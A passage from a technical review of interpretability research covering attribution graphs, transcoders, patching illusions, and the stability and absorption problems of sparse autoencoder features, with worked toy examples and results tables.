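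In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues published an extension, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, which splits a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Kissane and colleagues had done this for one route in the IOI circuit, but Kamath and colleagues do it for any head that matters for an edge in the graph.

First they have to know which heads those are. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can pass through any head or skip them all, so there are 13 choices per layer and about 138 billion routes across ten layers, before counting token positions. The researchers avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. They use SAEs on the residual stream because errors built up from layer to layer in the alternatives they tried. But this makes edges through MLPs depend on the prompt again,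 a problem that transcoders had solved.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only where these heads read them, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced other common names for aunts.

With this method, Kamath and colleagues found that when the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend strongly if the colour and the fruit fit together, and others if they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Unexpectedly, they found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the one in the question. The same heads also appear to help check sums such as 18+5=23.

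On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attended to the option marked by "correct answer" features, but error terms hid most of how the model determined which answer was correct.

### Tools, scale and cost

In May 2025, Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, a library for computing these graphs on open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). It also displays the graphs and lets researchers change a feature's strength to see the effect on the output. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list Gemma 2 2B, a small Llama model and Qwen3-4B among the models it supports, and mention a separate library from EleutherAI, a research group. Researchers studying other models may have to train the transcoders first, which takes far more computing than drawing the graphs.

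Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) provide open software for this in *CLT-Forge*. They trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. They compressed the activations for 300 million tokens from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Across this model and GPT-2, they report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Gemma 3 4B, which processes images as well as text. The paper used per-layer transcoders, and a single graph often contained many near-duplicate visual features. Cross-layer transcoders are meant to remove this redundancy.

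| Model | Type of transcoder | Features in total | Training time on one H100 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Cross-layer | 1.0 million | 136 hours | Draye and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B | Cross-layer | 2 million | 210 hours (estimate) | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 4B | Per-layer | 5.6 million | 480 hours | Yang and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B | Cross-layer | 5 million | 3,844 hours (estimate) | Ameisen and colleagues |

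The rows differ in the amount of training data, so they show only roughly how the resources needed for training grow with model size. Training happens once, but every new graph has to be interpreted. Yang and colleagues computed a graph for a simple question about an image in 20 minutes on one H100. Finding out what its roughly 1,000 features respond to took 20 hours, and people then had to group them.

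Their graphs suggest that features combining what something looks like with what it means appear only from about layer 20 of 34. The graphs also suggest why the model miscounts the fingers on a six-fingered hand. Features for hands strongly activate features for "five", which outweigh the visual evidence for six.

Finding circuits in larger models takes less compute with fewer SAEs. One group of researchers put SAEs at just four points in the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, about ten layers apart, and used gradient descent to learn which features to keep. This method selects features together, so it can account for those that matter only in combination. One of the resulting circuits had fewer than 20 features and kept 95% of the model's performance on its task, without any error nodes. For a task about looking up names in a Python dictionary, the circuit suggested that the model checks for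 a missing name by looking for repeated tokens, and the researchers used this to write a prompt that made it answer incorrectly. Because these circuits leave out everything between the four points, they show which information the model needs but not how the model computes it.

Transcoders also work on image generators. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced circuits in FLUX.1, a model that turns random noise into a picture in four steps. The text side of the model supplied 89.9% of the contributions in the graphs in the first step, but only 5.4% in the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the images, while suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it.

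Mazur and colleagues also tested whether a graph is better than a simple ranking for choosing which features to change, a comparison that most circuit studies leave out. FLUX.1 tends to draw some objects in their usual red even when the prompt specifies another colour, such as white for a stop sign. The researchers suppressed the model's main feature for red along with three others. When they picked the three from the graph, 82.1% of the images had the requested colour, compared with 76.7% when they picked the features most often active alongside the red one. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but picking from the graph ruined the object in fewer images, 13.8% compared with 21.7%. The graphs are far from complete. For features on the image side, other features supply only 46% of the input that the graph is meant to explain, and error nodes supply 30%.

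## Whether feature circuits describe what the model really does

Mazur and colleagues used their graphs to choose which features to suppress, but a graph can be useful for that without showing how the model works. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate three claims about a feature that are easy to confuse. Take a feature that seems to represent positive sentiment in film reviews:

- It *predicts* the behaviour if it is active when the model goes on to call a review positive.
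- Editing it *changes* the behaviour if strengthening it makes the model call a bad review positive.
- The model *uses* it if the model's verdict depends on the feature when nobody is interfering.

A feature circuit is a claim about what the model uses to produce its output, but the usual evidence for it is that editing features changes the output. Such an edit can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use the edited feature. A feature can also predict the output without affecting it, as a feature for exclamation marks might if later layers ignore it.

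### Keeping the error term

To test a feature, a researcher changes its strength and puts the edited activation back into the model. If $h$ is the original activation, $D$ is the SAE's decoder matrix, $z$ holds the feature strengths and $z'$ holds the strengths after the edit, the careful way to do this is

$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

This adds only the difference the edit makes and keeps the rest of the activation, including the error term. The alternative, replacing the whole activation with the decoded $z'$, also deletes the error term.

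Suppose an activation is (3, 1) and later layers add its two numbers. If the SAE describes the activation using one feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 2, the reconstruction is (2, 0) and the error is (1, 1).

| Edit | Activation, error kept | Output | Activation, error deleted | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 4 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Feature set to zero | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |

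Removing the feature lowers the output by 2. A researcher who also deletes the error sees the output drop from 4 to 0, and credits the feature with twice its true effect. The first row is a *null edit*, which changes no feature and so should not change the output. With a real SAE, a null edit can do considerable damage, as it did with Conmy and Nanda's steering SAE.

Keeping the reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the model could produce the edited activation by itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest using feature strengths that occur naturally, comparing the edit with an equally large change in a random direction, and checking whether unrelated behaviour changes too.

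### The patching illusion

Even a careful, successful edit doesn't prove that the model normally uses the edited direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction the model doesn't normally use can still make it behave as if a concept had changed.

Suppose a layer's activation has two dimensions and is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. Later layers don't use the first number, so this difference between the prompts doesn't affect the output. The second number would affect the output if it changed, but it is zero on both prompts. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction *disconnected* and the second *dormant*.

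Now patch from A into B along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The patch changes B's activation only along $v$:

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

The two dot products are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$. The activation becomes (0, 1), and later layers respond to its second coordinate, which is always zero in normal use.

| Patched from A into B | Resulting activation | Number that later layers read |
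|---|---|---|
| Disconnected direction | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Dormant direction | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

The diagonal patch has an effect that replacing the entire activation doesn't, because it takes the difference between the prompts along the disconnected direction and writes part of it into the dormant one. The model may normally route this information elsewhere.

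Makelov and colleagues found such a case in the IOI circuit. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send the position signal to the name movers in later layers. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to search its neurons for a direction that would push the model towards the wrong name, and ran the same search on the residual stream after layer 8. They checked each direction by removing the part that seemed disconnected, and separately by patching everything at that location. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model favours the wrong name on average.

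| Patch | MLP neurons, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, the effect mostly disappears under the two checks, and patching all the neurons even makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, the effect survives both checks. The S-inhibition heads also write to the residual-stream direction, which is close to the direction that most affects the name movers' attention (cosine similarity 0.78). So the search can find a direction that the model uses, but changing the answer isn't enough to show that it has found one.

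This illusion can easily arise in MLP neurons. The MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

They found the same pattern when models recalled facts. Patching one direction in an MLP layer could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while patching all the layer's neurons had almost no effect. This may explain why researchers can rewrite a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

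Alternatively, the layer might contain two directions that both carry the signal and normally cancel each other, and the patch might upset that balance. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is mathematically possible but find it implausible, because their results suggest that it would have to happen in nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate.

SAE features are probably less vulnerable to these illusions than directions found by searching for an effect on the answer, because SAE training doesn't select for that effect. SAEs on the residual stream or on MLP outputs also avoid the large space of neuron activity that doesn't affect the MLP's output. But a researcher who tests thousands of features and keeps the most effective ones is again selecting for effect, and may pick up some illusions.

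### Features that the model uses but can do without

A feature can matter even if removing it changes nothing, because a second feature may supply the same information, as happens with attention heads. The second feature may be active all along, in which case the model uses both. Or it may stay off until the first is removed, like a backup name mover, in which case the model normally uses only the first.

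Removing both features together would show that the model needs at least one of them. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher can check whether the second feature was already active before the edit. Holding later components at their normal values, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues did for the name movers, also helps. Ameisen and colleagues consider necessity too strict a test for a mechanism, because they often saw several mechanisms contribute to the same answer in parallel.

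### An attempt to explain whole predictions

Most circuit studies use a narrow task and a contrast between two prompts. David Udell instead tried to explain GPT-2 small's ordinary predictions, one prompt at a time, in a project described on the forum LessWrong. Udell followed Marks and colleagues' method for finding sparse feature circuits, using the model's prediction loss as the metric.

Udell wanted every feature and connection to add something to the explanation. The features closest to the output should be the easiest to make sense of, so Udell began with the strongest one for each of five prompts:

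| Prompt | Most likely next token | What the strongest feature promotes |
|---|---|---|
| "Copyright (C" | ")", 82% | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| "The biggest name in basketball is Michael" | "Jordan", 81% | Surnames of various Michaels |
| "Make America Great" | "Again", 95% | Capitalised transition words |
| "To be or not to be, that is the" | "question", 6% | "question" |
| "Good morning starshine, the Earth says" | "hello", 9% | Code |

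Udell counted only the features for closing parentheses and "question" as correct. That is strict, since surnames of people called Michael seem a reasonable step towards "Jordan". The results for connections between features were worse. For each of the two successful features, Udell looked at the three strongest inputs from earlier layers. Two had no clear meaning, and the third promoted casual exclamations, which doesn't explain why a model would close a parenthesis.

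But disabling features with a clear meaning often changed the output in sensible ways, so the features could pass an editing test even though the graph didn't explain the prediction. Udell concluded that SAEs trained separately at each point in the model can't be combined into full explanations, and that cross-layer methods are probably necessary.

Five prompts are too few to establish that. Using single prompts may also have made the search harder, because a feature that is active on almost any text can rank highly. Marks and colleagues' paired prompts cancel out many such features, which may partly explain why their agreement circuits were easier to understand.

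### The right answers from a different computation

Transcoders make connections between features easier to trace, but they introduce a new risk. An SAE describes what an activation contains, whereas a transcoder imitates a computation, and different computations can give the same answers. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a tiny model that returns the absolute value of each input. It uses two neurons per input:

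$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on varied inputs learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made a single input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that activates on $p$ and outputs $p$. The original model treats $p$ like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised $p$ when the model hadn't. The sparsity penalty encourages this because memorising $p$ takes only one active feature, while the faithful solution takes three.

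A feature of this kind can match the model on $p$ but not on other inputs, and tests on $p$ alone would miss the difference. Suppose its strength is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, and it writes that value to each of the first three outputs. On $p$ the strength is 1, so it gives the correct answer of 1, 1 and 1. On the input (1, 1, 0.5) the strength is 0.5, so by itself it gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, while the model gives 1, 1 and 0.5.

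Olah proposes making the transcoder match the model's slopes as well as its outputs. The first output depends only on the first input in the original model, but equally on the first three inputs in the memorised solution. Adding a penalty for this difference removed the memorised feature, although some other features were still slightly off. Olah doesn't think the slopes should match perfectly in a real model, where superposition probably blurs them.

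Ordinary transcoders have to match the model after every layer, which limits how far their computation can diverge from the model's, but cross-layer transcoders are less constrained. In a later experiment, researchers built a two-layer network that checks whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true *and* exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. The first layer checks each pair, and the second combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced all 16 possible cases perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer, because an active feature can write to later layers with little increase in the sparsity penalty. An attribution graph based on this transcoder would show a single step of computation, although the network uses two.

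### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their attribution graphs for only about a quarter of prompts, and they treat even the successful graphs as hypotheses about Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some of the failures come from the error nodes. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the errors can be much worse on unusual text. For example, Claude refused a request for password-stealing software that was disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling, but Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors.

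For many other prompts, such as "Aunt Sally", holding attention fixed made the graph essentially useless. The later work on attention addresses only part of the problem.

By default, the graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that switch off when it recognises a name. To explain a confident wrong answer, a researcher has to find out why these features stayed off, and there are tens of millions of inactive features to consider. Comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin" narrows the search, but the researcher has to guess the right comparison first.

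Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well the graphs predict the effects of edits in the original model. For pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that disabling the earlier feature had on the later one. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over further layers, especially in the size of the effects, so a short connection in a graph is more reliable than a long chain. Making the dictionary larger didn't help, and seemed to make both kinds of mismatch somewhat worse.

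The case studies used less demanding tests. Lindsey and colleagues usually changed several features at once and chose the layer where the edit had the largest effect. Their procedure also holds activations before that layer fixed, which guarantees that some results agree with the graph. They therefore rely most on changes in what the model writes, such as "Sacramento" in place of "Austin".

### A replication on a known mechanism

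The Greater-Than task lets researchers compare a feature circuit with an independent explanation. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found MLP neurons in GPT-2 small that promote years after the start year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes training a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features for the same model and tracing the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

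The graph showed a dense flow of information from the "11" to the final position, as expected, and many influential features did promote larger numbers. But the match was only partial:

- The strongest feature for the answer "18" mainly promoted years above 60, with little regard for the start year. It would support 62 even after a start year of 90.
- Another feature contributed only when the start year was 11, more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison.
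- The feature ranked 14th out of 137 promoted *small* numbers, which is the opposite of the task.
- One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones. It also activated before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

For many features, the texts that activated them most strongly also didn't seem to match the years they promoted. The Goodfire researchers couldn't explain this, but they suggest that studying features one at a time may miss how they interact, and that choosing them from one prompt may have included distractors. The replication didn't edit the features, so it doesn't show whether GPT-2 really uses a parity feature here or the transcoder introduced one.

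The transcoder had a token accuracy of 59%, which the researchers consider consistent with Ameisen and colleagues' results. Some newer figures are far higher. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model agreed with the original on 98.7% of next tokens when tested on 50 prompts for each stage of the task. That figure can't be compared directly with the 50% match for Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model, which was measured on harder and more varied prompts.

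The 2026 paper found no "extractive" circuits in its smallest model, and it uses the 98.7% figure to rule out a poor transcoder as the reason. That conclusion is too strong, because Olah's example shows that a transcoder can match a model's outputs while computing them differently. A circuit missing from the replacement could therefore still exist in the original model.

### Features that look alike

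A researcher reading a graph also has to know what each feature does, and the usual descriptions can mislead even for simple concepts. In a May 2026 research update from Anthropic, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features for "green". Both responded to similar text, promoted similar words and were in the middle layers. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other did nothing.

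The difference between the two features is clear from the later features they connect to. The one that changed the answer connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other connects mainly to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours in software. To test this second feature, the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green. Suppressing the feature changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue. So the model can use this feature, but evidently didn't need it for the question about grass, even though it was active.

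The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one of them changed the answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, and scored it by where it placed the right one:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{rank} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5.

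| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the standard descriptions, Claude did barely better than chance. Adding downstream connections improved its score from 0.446 to 0.355 (lower is better). In a group of four, this means the right feature's average rank improved from about 2.3 to about 2.1, compared with 2.5 for guessing. The improvement is modest and comes from only ten groups, so the more important result may be how little the standard descriptions helped.

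Ameisen and colleagues had made similar mistakes with arithmetic, where they could check a feature's behaviour on every sum. They had concluded from example texts that one feature was for sums ending in 5, but it was for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They expect such errors to be more common with concepts like refusal, which have no complete list of cases to check.

### Evidence that would establish a circuit

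Lamsiyah and colleagues class a targeted edit with the predicted effect as only moderate evidence for a mechanism. They also want a circuit diagram to state how the researchers found each connection, because a correlation, a gradient estimate and a tested dependency are very different kinds of evidence. A convincing case for a feature circuit would include at least these steps:

1. Decide what each feature should do before editing it. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects.
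2. Keep the error term, use natural feature strengths where possible and compare the results with random edits of the same size.
3. Test the connections. Changing an early feature should change the later one, and holding the later feature at its normal value should block the part of the effect that passes through it.
4. Look for illusions by patching the whole component, and for backups by removing several features together.
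5. Try new prompts on which the proposed circuit and a plausible alternative predict different answers.

Some studies already do parts of this well. Lindsey and colleagues inferred from their graph that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhymes for a couplet at the line break, before starting the second line. This is a specific prediction about where the model uses the rhyme features, and changing them there affected the final word, while the same change at other tokens had no effect. But they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, and couldn't tell whether the transcoder had missed the rest or the model doesn't always plan. Mazur and colleagues reduced another source of bias by having people judge pairs of images without knowing which one came from an edited model.

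The position signal in the IOI task comes closest to meeting the full standard. Researchers know which heads write it and which heads read it, its residual-stream direction passes tests meant to detect an illusion, and Kissane and colleagues confirmed the importance of "and" by changing the prompts. Establishing this about one signal in a 2019 model took several studies.

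## Whether a dictionary finds stable and complete units

Every feature circuit depends on the dictionary that supplied its features. If a larger SAE or a second training run gives different features, researchers could draw a different circuit for the same behaviour. Bricken and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a large enough dictionary might settle on the model's "true features". In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) required such features to be unique (every good dictionary finds the same ones), complete (none is missing) and atomic (none is a mixture of simpler ones). Their tests, which Nanda helped to design and write up, suggest that no dictionary size gives such a set.

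### Larger dictionaries split features and combine them

When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, a broad feature is often replaced by several narrower ones, which is called *feature splitting*. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three features in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Splitting does little harm if the narrower features are easy to recognise. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a Gemma Scope SAE with one feature for tokens starting with a small "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Either a single feature for both cases or a separate one for each could be useful, depending on the question.

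Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries do anything besides splitting features. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 small and moved features from one SAE into another, a method they call *stitching*. If adding a feature from the larger SAE improves the smaller one's reconstruction, the smaller one lacked that information. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had the information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

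Adding features that had no close match in the smaller dictionary (a cosine similarity below 0.7) mostly improved it. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them responds to "make sure". When it is active, the smaller SAE's average squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smallest SAE has just one feature per dimension, so it would be expected to miss some, but larger SAEs also kept adding new features at each increase in size tested, up to 12,288 features.

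Some features in the larger SAEs closely matched several features in a smaller one, which splitting doesn't explain. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-feature dictionary, even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

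To look for features that combine simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE represented each direction as a sum of about four of its own 2,304 features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

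Many features share components. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, and the rest could include something specific to Einstein. The shared components may also come from the SAE rather than the model, because the SAE can use one fewer active feature if its "Einstein" direction already includes "scientist".

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

That would be a case of feature absorption, the problem that Matryoshka SAEs are meant to reduce. Chanin and colleagues, who named it, studied it through spelling, where the right answer is always known. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to give the first letter of a word and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read that letter from the model's activations. Then they looked for SAE features that also detected the first letter.

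One feature in layer 3 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.81 out of 1. Yet it does not activate on "short", a word that the model can spell and the probe classifies correctly. A feature for the word "short" activates instead. Its direction points only slightly towards S, with a cosine similarity to the probe of 0.12, about a fifth of the S feature's. But it is about five times as strong, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the activation as the S feature would.

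Disabling the "short" feature hurt the model's spelling of the word far more than disabling any other feature. After the researchers removed the S direction from the feature, disabling it no longer had a significant effect. The activation therefore still contains the information that "short" starts with S, but a researcher watching the S feature would miss it.

Chanin and colleagues also proved that the sparsity penalty rewards this. Let $f_1$ stand for "starts with S" and $f_2$ for "short", as two perpendicular directions of length 1. The activation is $f_1$ on other S words and $f_1 + f_2$ on "short". The number $\delta$ sets the amount of absorption, from 0 to 1, and the two SAE features have these encoder directions $u$ and decoder directions $d$:

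$$u_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad d_1 = f_1, \qquad u_2 = f_2, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

On "short", the S feature has strength $1 - \delta$ and the "short" feature has strength 1. The decoder outputs $(1-\delta)f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$, so the reconstruction is perfect for any $\delta$. But the total strength is $2 - \delta$, which is lowest at full absorption ($\delta = 1$). Nothing changes on other S words, so increasing $\delta$ lowers the training loss.

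The proof lets $d_2$ grow longer than 1, which most SAE training prevents. Holding it at length 1 raises the strength of the "short" feature to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, but absorption still pays:

| Absorption, $\delta$ | Strength of S feature | Strength of "short" feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Limiting the number of active features in an SAE also encourages absorption, since full absorption leaves one feature active instead of two. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some TopK SAEs and hundreds from Gemma Scope. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

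Their measure probably understates the problem, because it counts a word only if the letter's own features are completely inactive and one other feature clearly carries the letter. In a test on artificial data, where the child feature appeared with its parent 95% of the time, the parent weakened only to about two-thirds of its usual strength, which the measure would not count. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to another token.

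Absorption can make one simple step in the model look like many steps in a feature circuit. A circuit for "starts with S" might need the S feature plus every word-specific feature that has absorbed it.

### Too few or too many active features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that a dictionary trained with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features. Most comparisons instead treat L0 as a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, with no correct value.

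It is easiest to see with an SAE that may use only one feature at a time. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, and suppose that half the activations containing $b$ are $b$ alone and half are $a + b$. With the correct features, the SAE reconstructs $b$ perfectly but has to leave out half of $a + b$. If it tilts the second feature towards $a$, to $0.8b + 0.6a$, it does slightly worse on $b$ and far better on $a + b$:

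| Activation | Squared error with correct feature | Squared error with tilted feature |
|---|---|---|
| $b$ | 0 | 0.36 |
| $a + b$ | 1 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Training will therefore produce the tilted feature, even though it mixes two concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in artificial data with five features, two of them active on average. They started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8 instead of 2. Training moved the SAE away from the correct features, and four of them picked up some of the fifth, which they tended to occur with.

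Reversing the correlation, so that the features tended not to occur together, made the mixtures negative. This could be a serious problem in language, where most pairs of topics rarely occur together. For example, a feature for French poetry might include a small negative component of a feature for Harry Potter.

In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, held to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. A researcher comparing the two on the usual plot of sparsity against reconstruction would reject the correct dictionary.

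An L0 that is too high also mixes features. In this test, many features survived an L0 of 18, while an L0 of 5 damaged all of them. A high L0 can do more damage on other data. In the artificial test by Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), TopK lost most of the true features when $k$ rose from 20 to 50. Their paper, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, proposes a training method that adjusts each feature's bias until the feature is active about as often as intended. This method also depends on good settings. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, it recovered 100% of the features with the right range of target frequencies and 3.9% with the wrong one.

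Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for it by measuring how similar the feature directions are, since features that share components overlap more. In the artificial data, the average similarity was lowest at the true L0. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Individual features also identified known concepts best at an L0 of around 200. The minimum is sometimes broad, so this method is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one.

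Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they are too sparse if the correct L0 is 200. This agrees with Smith's finding that dictionaries trained at a higher L0 were better, even when used at a lower one. Features would also be less convenient to work with, since the sparsity that keeps the list of active features short may distort them.

### Different runs, different features

A dictionary also depends on its random initialization. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared SAEs for Llama 3 8B that differed only in initialization and found that they shared as few as 30% of their features. TopK SAEs were less consistent than standard ones.

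Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M at each of three values of $k$. They called a feature stable if both of the other runs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. At $k = 64$, 64% of features were stable, compared with 56% at $k = 128$ and 3.4% at $k = 256$. Most features at $k = 256$ were barely active or dead, but even among the live features, only about 16% were stable.

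The apparent conflict with the advice to raise L0 to about 200 may come from the difference in the size of the models' activations. Pythia-70M's activations have only 512 dimensions, so 256 active features is half the number of dimensions. Gemma 2 2B's have 2,304, so 200 is less than a tenth.

The stable features seem to be the same from run to run, not just similar in direction. In matched pairs, the two features were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90. Features with close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to reappear, although Lim and colleagues had expected isolated directions to be the most stable. This property alone predicted stability much better than how often a feature was active. They suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts, which every run represents with many features. All their runs used the same data in the same order,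 which probably increased the agreement.

The unstable features may matter less than one would expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Together, though, they occupy subspaces that reappear from run to run. Two runs can find the same plane but different directions within it, so comparing the directions one by one misses what the runs share.

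Consistency between runs also depends on the architecture. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), standard SAEs for GPT-2 small were more consistent than TopK SAEs at an L0 of about 32, and Matryoshka SAEs were less consistent than either. The nesting that reduces absorption in Matryoshka SAEs may therefore make their features less reproducible.

More training data helps SAEs learn stable features, but reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much data they need. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. With 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference. But for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features had a strict one-to-one match in the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million. More data did not consistently reduce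 absorption or make features easier to describe. Ghosh and colleagues also show mathematically that extra data leads to the same features only if the training objective has a single best dictionary.

### The case for atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) accept that SAEs vary but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They assume that a model builds every representation from a large, fixed set of *atoms*, with only a few active at once. A small dictionary can't hold every atom, so it should learn the most common ones, and larger dictionaries should keep these and add rarer ones.

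A person who saw a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree" to describe that view in one word instead of two. But describing a tree in a field would then take "sidewalktree" plus another invented word, "nosidewalk". If trees and sidewalks often appear separately, "tree" and "sidewalk" are the better vocabulary. Peng and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the atoms appear in enough different combinations, any dictionary that is smaller than the atomic one but still describes everything exactly must use at least twice as many features as the atomic one on some inputs.

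For dictionaries that are too small to describe everything, they prove that an SAE of size $m$ with a suitable L0 recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $p_i$ is how often the atom appears, $T(m)$ is the total frequency of all the atoms after the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. The guarantee is weak. Suppose the frequencies fall off as $1/i^2$. The total $T(m)$ is then roughly proportional to $1/m$, so with $C = 1$ the result covers only the $\sqrt{m}$ most common atoms. That is 64 out of a dictionary of 4,096.

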